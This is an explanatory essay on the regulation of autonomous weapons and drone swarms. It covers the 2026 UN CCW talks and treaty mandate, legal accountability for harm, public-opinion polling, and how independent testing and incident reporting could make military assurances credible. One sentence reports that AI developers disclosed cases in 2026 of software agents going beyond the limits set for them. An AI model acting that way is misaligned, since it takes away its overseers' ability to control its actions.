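The December draft did not contain the word "predictable". By July 2026 the chair had added a paragraph requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. It saw both the paragraph and the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate as ways to apply the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks.

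At the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September, Mexico, Spain, Peru and Panama defended the new words. Mexico considered them the basis for meaningful human control and accountability. Spain called them cornerstones for complying with humanitarian law.

Another group could accept the words with a qualifier, and France, Australia, Singapore and Japan favoured "adequately" or "sufficiently". Singapore noted that some delegations, such as the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard a weapon would have to meet. Neither "adequately" nor the "sufficiently" in the ICRC's proposed ban specifies that standard.

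Britain also wanted the phrase "sufficiently predictable" but had doubts about "traceable". Some delegates took "traceable" to mean that investigators could trace an attack to the person responsible, but British officials pointed out that engineers usually use it to mean that someone can reconstruct how an AI system was built, what data it used and how it reached a decision. The officials preferred to refer only to explainability.

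The most serious objection was that these terms come from engineering, not law. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms in humanitarian law. The American delegation did not criticize the terms in that session, but it wanted the text to clearly separate existing legal duties from everything else. If a text presents a new requirement as old law, a country that accepts it may later be accused of having broken the law for years.

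Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which attended as observers, gave the best reply. They agreed that humanitarian law does not list predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that a commander cannot take precautions or weigh the expected harm to civilians without being able to foresee the effects of an attack. They suggested that states that could not agree on the four labels could put the substance elsewhere in the text, and thought much of it was already there. The ban on effects that cannot be anticipated covered predictability, and a new recommendation that states keep operational logs would cover traceability.

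This compromise depended on keeping the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, but the report that the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September left it out. At a meeting the following week, Brazil and the ICRC complained about this omission. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba also regretted the removal of references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and Norway and Ireland pointed to other omissions.

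| Provision | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for human judgement and control | Included | Included |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Left out |
| Human approval before the weapon changes its mission significantly | Recommended | Left out |
| New legal review after a major modification | Recommended | Left out |
| "Predictable" and "reliable" | Not used, then added by July | Left out |

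Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil slightly overstated its case when it said that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to predictability and reliability. The December draft used neither word, although it included much of the same idea by requiring users to anticipate the weapon's effects.

The chair told the same meeting that the adopted report describes what an autonomous weapon is, requires control and human judgement, and calls for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The United States praised the description of an autonomous weapon, which it said had "long eluded" the group. The ICRC welcomed the statement that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, but regretted that the report mostly restates general principles and gives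 developers and users little specific guidance.

States also disagree about the report they agreed to. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Austria wanted the report to become the basis of a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Pressure for a treaty grew before the conference. By August more than 70 states, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

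Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The delegates finished at about 4.45 am on Saturday 21 November, after arguing for hours over a few words.

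One of those words was "negotiate", which some delegations opposed. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties had settled on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. Until states adopt an instrument, the decision creates no new limits on any weapon.

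The change of verb matters because diplomats who negotiate a treaty have accepted that a treaty is the goal, and a country that refuses to sign has to explain why. Under the new mandate, a country can help write the whole text and then propose that it remain voluntary. Still, the new mandate is for the instrument itself, while the earlier one was only for "elements".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

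The states that had resisted a treaty mandate gave their reasons mainly before the conference. In September the United States called for more time, expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply existing law. India worried about stigmatising new technology, and Israel stressed that the experts' report did not predetermine the nature of any agreement. In November Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said of the balance between countries that some have the power and some have the majority.

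### Existing law or a new treaty

Autonomous weapons are already subject to international humanitarian law. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions. Nobody at the talks disputed that these rules apply.

Defenders of the existing rules can argue that it is a strength for the rules to be general. A commander may not launch an attack that she cannot direct at a military target or limit as the law requires, whatever software the weapon runs, so the rule also covers swarm designs that nobody has invented yet. A treaty finished in 2028 might define autonomous weapons too narrowly to cover those of 2035, or forbid a system that would have spared civilians. Russia claims that such weapons can reduce harm. The UN General Assembly,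 which has pressed for progress on rules, also recognised in resolution 80/57 that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

Singapore also wants binding rules, but it warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join.

The case for new rules is that the general duties require a commander to achieve a certain result but don't specify how long a swarm may search, how many attacks it may make, or whether it may target people at all. Two armies can apply the same duty in good faith and reach very different answers, and neither has to publish its reasoning. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches". A treaty could set common limits before armies and manufacturers commit to incompatible ones.

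Specific rules would also help where the general duties require judgements that software makes badly. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without risking killing someone who was wounded or surrendering. It therefore wants a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger. A commander could follow that rule without estimating how well a camera recognises raised hands. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminal groups would acquire such weapons once armies had them, and humanitarian law does not govern ordinary policing.

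Both sides can cite the treaty against anti-personnel mines. Production and trade fell after 1997 even though several major powers never joined, which suggests a treaty can change behaviour without them. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty, so even an established ban can lose members when they feel threatened.

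A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than one on mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but one drone could comply with the treaty while a physically identical one violates it, because of software that an army can change in minutes. This is a strong reason not to treat a treaty as a guarantee, but a much weaker reason not to have one, because existing law has the same problem and gives inspectors fewer specific things to look for.

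### What the rules would require of a swarm

The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Under this wording, a swarm could count as a single system, which would strengthen the case for a legal review of the swarm as well as of each drone. However, a swarm that only divides up targets its operator has picked would probably not meet the description, just as it does not require the Pentagon's senior review.

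Existing law can already require specific precautions. Suppose twelve drones attack four rocket launchers beside a village, and each explosion has a 2% chance of killing a family of five. Expected civilian deaths are 0.1 per explosion, or 1.2 if all twelve drones explode. If one hit is enough to destroy a launcher, the commander needs only four explosions, with 0.4 expected deaths. The other eight would add 0.8 expected deaths and very little military advantage. Her duty to take feasible precautions would then require her to prevent several drones from attacking the same launcher. But she has to know that this might happen, and she would not learn it by assessing one drone at a time.

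The December draft would have given her more specific requirements. Its limit on the number of attacks would apply to the whole group, so the total would have to stay within that limit even if the swarm split. The draft would also accept self-deactivation as an alternative to an operator's order, so a jammed swarm that nobody could recall could still comply if each drone carried a shutdown timer.

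Its rule on changes to the mission is harder to apply. If a drone takes over a lost drone's target, its own task has changed, but the group is still attacking the targets that people approved. If a swarm starts searching a neighbouring village on its own, the mission has changed. For cases in between, negotiators would have to decide whether "significantly" refers to a change in what one drone does or in what the whole group does, which matters more for civilians.

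The ICRC's proposals would have the clearest effect. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of what to exclude, it describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning but is civilian again by the time of the strike. These rules would permit the twelve drones over the sea to attack warships. They would forbid the reported search for soldiers near Bakhmut and autonomous attacks on civilian cars merely because soldiers sometimes use them.

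### Who answers for harm that nobody intended

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and the UN drafts repeat that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. This does not identify which person should be held accountable. Criminal law usually requires that someone meant to cause the harm or knew it would happen, and the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty when they fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a drone cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not apply if no person committed one.

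A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that she cannot direct may be criminally responsible for the civilians it kills. In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb from near the limit of their range and killed seven people. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that distance, and in 2007 it convicted the Croatian Serb leader, Milan Martić, of attacking civilians. The prosecutors did not have to show that he had chosen those seven victims, but they had other evidence of his purpose, including his public statements. By analogy, an officer who sent a swarm over a town after reading that it could not tell cars from troop carriers might be convicted even though the drones selected the cars as targets.

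The case for blaming the commander is weaker if she was misled. If engineers knew that the swarm sometimes went outside its area limit, and a manager removed that result from the report, the manager may deserve more blame than the commander. But courts often protect military suppliers. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law barred claims arising from combat.

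The hardest case is an accident that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. For example, engineers may have tested the swarm and the commander may have kept it away from known civilians, but a rare interaction between the drones still sends them into a school. Probably nobody would have committed a crime. The state may not even have broken the law, since many lawyers think that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not a violation. Families would then depend on the state's goodwill for compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when its navy shot down an airliner in 1988, without accepting legal liability.

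The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. This would give the state that chose to use the weapon a reason to test more carefully. It would not punish anyone, however, and a rich army might treat the payments as a running cost. Claimants would also need evidence of what the swarm had done. Without logs, an investigator may be unable to tell an unforeseeable accident from a fault that somebody knew about and ignored, so the loss of "traceable" from the UN text is as serious for victims as the loss of "predictable".

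## Public trust and why assurances fail to persuade

Families who cannot see a swarm's logs have to take the army's word for what happened, just as the public has to take an official's word that a swarm is under control. Trust in the official is justified only to the extent that the swarm and the people in charge of it are trustworthy, meaning that they do what was promised. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the goal should be well-placed trust rather than more trust.

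The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system more than it deserved. A swarm with an excellent record in secret tests could deserve more trust than it gets, because people outside the army would have no reason to trust it. Public trust can rise after an advertising campaign even if the drones are no safer, and it may not change when better software makes them safer, because the public may not notice.

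People also distrust armed drones for different reasons. Some fear a malfunction, such as a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Others object morally to machines killing people, and would object even if a drone never made a mistake. In a passage quoted by openDemocracy, the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* argued that states should heed the many people who find the idea "shocking and unacceptable". People also fear that a dictator or a terrorist could use drones that work perfectly.

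If engineers cut the rate of wrong attacks from one sortie in 1,000 to one in a million, people who fear malfunctions should be reassured, provided they believe the figure. The improvement would not address the moral objection, and it would make misuse slightly more worrying, because more reliable drones would also be more useful to a dictator. A promise that a person will decide on every strike does address the moral objection, but keeping it depends on how an army behaves, which no engineer can guarantee.

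### What people tell pollsters

The best-known figures come from three online surveys that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2021) reproduces the question. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war.

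| Fieldwork | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The last survey covered 20,505 adults, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Ipsos says opposition grew after 2017, but it also added countries between surveys, which could account for some of the difference. Views varied widely by country. In 2018, 50% of Indian respondents supported the weapons, while 78% of Turkish respondents opposed them, according to Ipsos' 2019 summary. Opposition also increased with age in the last survey, from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74.

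The wording is fairly neutral for a question that a campaign paid for, but it mentions moral implications and gives no reason why an army might want such weapons.

The 2018 survey also asked opponents for their reasons. According to Amnesty International USA, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable. Opponents made up 61% of respondents, so about 40% of all respondents gave the moral reason. If they meant this literally, test results should not change their minds.

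American polls in early 2026 also found majorities for human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. Three-quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and not be left entirely to AI. A smaller majority, 57%, opposed ever allowing AI weapons to kill without a human making the final decision, while 29% were in favour.

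In those results, 1,661 people wanted human judgement and 632 would let the weapon decide, so at least 93 people must have given both answers. The second item may have confused some of them, because it was a yes-or-no question with "agree" and "disagree" as the answers. Others may have thought that people should choose when and where to use a weapon and then let it pick its own targets. That view is close to the Pentagon's position, so a majority for "meaningful human judgement" does not show that most people oppose the Pentagon's policy.

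Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) included a chart of opinion in Germany, France, the United States, Canada and Britain. The chart probably came from a poll that the British firm Public First conducted for Politico in the same five countries, with at least 2,000 respondents in each. Politis' *Western Publics Fear Global War Within Five Years* dates the poll to 6–9 February.

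*Politico*, a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 33% of Germans wanted their government to allow AI systems to make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if those systems were less transparent. It gives 26% for the other four countries, but torre.news' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026) gives no more than 22%. In all five countries, more people preferred humans to decide, from 47% in Germany to 57% in Britain.

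The torre.news article suggests that German opinion may have shifted greatly since 2021, when a campaign's Ipsos poll found only 19% in favour. But different wording could explain much of the 14-point difference, because the later poll compared machines with human decision-makers and mentioned transparency, while the Ipsos question did neither.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each country to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89).

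This sounds much more permissive than the results of the Ipsos surveys for the campaign. One likely reason is that the survey item describes a defensive system and "enemy units", so respondents may have pictured tanks rather than people. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that offensive weapons are more central to the debate.

The researchers also compared people's ratings with their other beliefs. Ratings of the autonomous defence system were about four times as strongly associated with the belief that AI benefits society as with moral opposition to lethal autonomy (0.74 against −0.17 on a common scale). An army's statements may therefore matter less to the public than people's everyday experience of AI. However, the survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that these beliefs caused the ratings.

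People who saw AI as riskier were also slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want their own army to be without it. It is therefore hard to predict how a general loss of confidence in AI would affect opinion about weapons. The Ukrainian-language site Irtafax reported that in September 2026, between 45% and 51% of respondents in six Western countries wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, but that poll did not concern weapons.

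### How context changes people's answers

Public opinion has some legal importance because of the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under, among other things, the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite public revulsion as evidence of those dictates.

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons. She wrote in a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva that most of the military personnel in her sample were also opposed, and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution.

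In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked Americans a version of the same question but gave some of them more context. Opposition weakened when people read that autonomous weapons would be more useful than the alternatives, for instance in protecting American troops, or that other countries were developing them. Carpenter criticised these added conditions. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), where he called her survey "path-breaking" and accepted that it had revealed widespread opposition.

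The two findings are compatible. A question without context measures a first reaction, which may be what "conscience" means. Adding context brings the question closer to the choice a government faces, but the context can assume what is in dispute. If a researcher tells people that a weapon protects soldiers, for example, they no longer have to consider whether it works.

Later polling confirms that public support for autonomous weapons depends partly on whether rivals develop them. In 2025, Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed them first. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a talk that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology. Gallup's figures suggest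 that this is true of some people, but nearly half of respondents still did not express support.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka investigated which of three objections to autonomous weapons matter most to Americans: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who would be responsible for the harm, and that automated killing is undignified. Support depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than systems with human operators. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about dignity affected support, and they mention no effect of responsibility in their summary of the results.

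They later repeated part of this work with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive of using autonomous weapons overall.

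These experiments are encouraging for engineers. Many people who say machines should never kill may also worry about mistakes, and could become less opposed if mistakes became rarer. But participants in an experiment usually accept the error rate the researcher gives them, since it is part of an imaginary scenario, while an army has to convince people that the error rate it claims is true.

### Swarms and the film "Slaughterbots"

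None of the survey questions described above mentions swarms. The closest, from Jungherr and colleagues, is about an AI system that controls drones to disrupt enemy communications. It does not specify whether the drones coordinate, and they do not attack anyone. Ipsos asked about weapons that select their own targets, so its results do not apply to a swarm that divides up targets its operator has picked.

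A researcher could fill this gap by asking half of a sample about one autonomous drone and the other half about 100 drones that coordinate, with the same expected number of civilian deaths in both cases. If the second group objected more, the swarm itself would be part of what people object to. People might find a swarm more frightening because nobody directs each drone, but they might also see it as just another weapon.

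Commentators often credit the eight-minute film "Slaughterbots" with shaping how people imagine swarms. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released it in November 2017. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that use facial recognition to find people and explosives to kill them. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and student activists. The film quickly passed two million views on YouTube, and campaigners screened it at the UN talks in Geneva that month.

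The film cannot have created public opposition to autonomous weapons, since 55% of Carpenter's respondents were opposed four years earlier and 56% of Ipsos's were opposed ten months earlier. It may have contributed to the later rise to 61%, but so may the change in countries surveyed and everything else people read about AI in 2018. Even if each of the film's two million views had come from a different American adult, fewer than 1% of American adults would have seen it, although news coverage brought the idea to many more people.

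The film may have influenced what people fear more than how many are afraid. It shows people misusing drones that never malfunction. Scharre replied that defenders could stop such drones with something as simple as chicken wire, and Russell and his co-authors answered that cheap autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction. They disagreed about defences and how many drones an attacker could buy. An army that responds to the film by promising that its drones will stay inside their geofence does not address the fear of misuse.

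### Why people might reasonably doubt an assurance

The polls measure support for weapons, not belief in official statements, so they cannot show which reasons for doubt influence the public most. We can still ask which reasons should influence a sensible listener.

**Secrecy and self-interest** matter because officials would say much the same thing whether or not a swarm was safe. Suppose a listener thinks a new swarm is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, officials will certainly say so. If it is unsafe, they will still call it safe nine times out of ten, perhaps because they are too optimistic or have never seen the fault. After hearing them, the listener should put the chance that it is safe at:

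$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 53\%$$

A statement is persuasive only if the speaker would probably not have made it had it been false. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks a swarm is 50% likely to be safe, and an official assurance raises that to only 53%. No official has lied, but officials would have been almost as likely to give the assurance if the swarm were unsafe. Now suppose outside testers would pass 95% of safe swarms but only 10% of unsafe ones. A pass from them would raise the listener's confidence from 50% to about 90%.

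Secrecy alone is weak evidence that something is wrong, since armies hide good results as well as bad ones. Its main effect is to leave the public with only official assurances to rely on. People have less reason to believe those assurances when journalists, rather than armed forces, uncover most of the known trial accidents.

**"Human in the loop" has no fixed meaning.** It can mean a careful review or a two-second button press. Some officials instead promise human "judgement" or "involvement", which can end before launch. According to Head Topics' *Deutsche Sicherheit*, the German parliament's research service wrote in an unpublished opinion that a person must do more than start a drone's mission and define its target. Under the American directive, however, a weapon can be exempt from senior review if an operator chooses its targets. People who hear the phrase from both countries cannot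 tell whether they are being promised the same thing.

Officials could easily fix this problem by stating who chooses the target, how long that person has to decide, what she can see, and whether she can still cancel the attack. If they keep using the slogan after someone has asked for those details, people have good reason to be suspicious.

**Marketing can undermine the promise of control.** Developers tell buyers that a swarm will keep attacking after it loses contact with its operator. If officials then tell the public that an operator can always stop the swarm, at least one of those claims is false. The operator may be able to intervene only until the link fails, and a listener who notices this may stop believing officials' other assurances.

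**Policies can change under military pressure.** An official may truthfully say that people choose every target today, but the public also cares about what will happen in the next war. Britain is reportedly considering dropping its requirement on target choice, and Ukraine has talked with drone companies about looser rules. According to torre.news, the German government's coalition agreement no longer explicitly rules out lethal decisions by AI without human oversight, which the previous government had ruled out. Governments are entitled to change policy when circumstances change, but they should not expect people to treat a policy as a permanent guarantee.

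**AI developers have their own doubts.** In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon after it refused to lift its bans on using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, although he thought they might eventually prove necessary for defence. The Pentagon denied that it planned either use, but it did not want a supplier to set military policy and insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

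Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than an advertisement, because a company rarely risks losing a large customer by saying its product is unfit for a job. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. Its doubts concerned large general-purpose models, which are very different from a geofence monitor or the recognition software on a small drone. Those doubts give little reason to distrust every limit on a swarm, though they are a good reason not to let a language model direct one.

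The Pentagon's argument also has merit. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, so it seems odd to rely on a supplier to decide how an army fights. Many Americans seem willing to accept this arrangement anyway. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published during the dispute, reports a survey of 1,976 adults in which 79% wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that, among those who had heard of the dispute, 50% saw the threatened penalty against Anthropic as overreach and 35% as necessary.

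In 2026 AI developers also disclosed several cases in which software agents had gone beyond the limits set for them.

### How armed forces reply

Armed forces argue that secrecy protects soldiers, because an enemy could exploit any weakness that test results revealed. This is a good reason to withhold some results, but it gives the public no more reason to believe claims based on them. An army that chooses secrecy therefore has to accept some public doubt or find someone else to check its claims.

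Proponents also argue that enemies will not wait. A British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", as Semafor reports. If that is right, an army that insists on human approval could lose drones and soldiers to one that does not. This is an argument for using autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that they are safe. It can even undermine assurances, because when an official calls human control a handicap, listeners have reason to expect that the army will drop it. However, Semafor also quotes a senior American special operations officer who wants to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

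Another reply is that people make mistakes too. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct data, and soldiers can be tired, frightened or vengeful. This could be the most persuasive reply, since Rosendorf and colleagues found that opinion depends on how error-prone the weapons seem compared with human-operated ones. To use it honestly, an army would have to publish error rates for both kinds of weapon on similar missions and report the worst cases as well as the averages. Even a favourable comparison would not satisfy people who think a machine should not make the decision at all.

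Finally, militaries can point out that opinion shifts under threat, as Gallup and Horowitz found. A frightened public may let them use weapons that it rejects in peacetime, but permitting the weapons is different from trusting them. Some of the 53% in Gallup's poll may still think the weapons are dangerous but not want to face an enemy's without having their own. This reading fits the finding by Jungherr and colleagues that people who see more risk in AI are slightly more supportive of its military use. Such support could disappear after a ceasefire or a massacre.

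### Independent tests, incident reports and published limits

Airlines and nuclear power stations also ask people to accept a risk they cannot check for themselves. Both industries rely on outsiders to verify their claims and on rules that require operators to disclose problems.

| Practice | Civil aviation | Nuclear power | A possible version for swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | A regulator certifies each type of aircraft before it carries passengers | A regulator licenses each plant and sends inspectors | Testers outside the chain of command, with access to secret data |
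| Incident reporting | Crews can report mistakes confidentially, and independent investigators publish findings on accidents | Operators must report significant events, and an international scale ranks their severity | Reports of every attack outside the limits, with a public count |
| Published limits | Each aircraft has approved limits on things like speed and weight | Each plant's licence sets operating limits | Maximum duration, area and number of attacks for each kind of mission |

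Testers are useful only if they are independent in practice. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to false readings from a single sensor. The American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. A military testing office could fail in the same way if it depended on the manufacturer's data or lacked the staff to question that data.

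Independent testing is possible even when the details must stay secret. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the full results and publish only their verdict and any disagreements among them. They would be more convincing if they had published unfavourable verdicts before, because the public learns little from a tester who passes everything. Critics could also propose some of the test conditions, so the army couldn't choose only easy ones.

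Incident reporting works best when people can admit a mistake without ruining their careers. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Under a similar rule, a swarm operator who saw three drones leave their area might report it. The rule would have to exclude deliberate crimes, as it does in aviation.

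Armed forces already do some of this. After a serious crash, the US Air Force can hold one investigation for safety, in which witnesses may speak confidentially, and another that produces a public report. In 1981, the Pentagon published a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons. If it could do that during the Cold War, it could probably publish the number of times a swarm has exceeded its limits.

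Published limits would be credible partly because outsiders could detect when an army broke them. Suppose a government announces that its swarms never search for more than 20 minutes and never operate within 2 kilometres of a hospital. Anyone who filmed a drone circling for an hour, or found its wreckage in a hospital car park, could show that something had gone wrong. No photograph could disprove a promise of "appropriate human judgement". An enemy could exploit the published limits, however, by waiting out the 20 minutes or hiding beside the hospital. The government could reduce this risk by publishing only the maximum search time and often setting a much shorter one.

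Such measures will probably work less well for weapons than for airliners. An airline loses customers after a fatal crash, and investigators can usually reach the site. When a swarm hits the wrong house, the wreckage may be behind enemy lines, and the victims have no vote in the country that sent it and no regulator there to represent them. The polls also leave out most of these people. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the nine countries they surveyed do not include Ukraine or any other active conflict zone.

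Estimates of civilian deaths can vary widely depending on who does the counting. In the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians, while Airwars, a group that collects local reports of civilian harm, estimates at least 8,000. Some of the gap may come from claims that nobody can confirm, but the coalition also dismissed many reports for lack of evidence. A system for reporting swarm incidents would therefore need to accept reports from hospitals, journalists and residents, and an independent investigator would need the drones' logs to check those reports.
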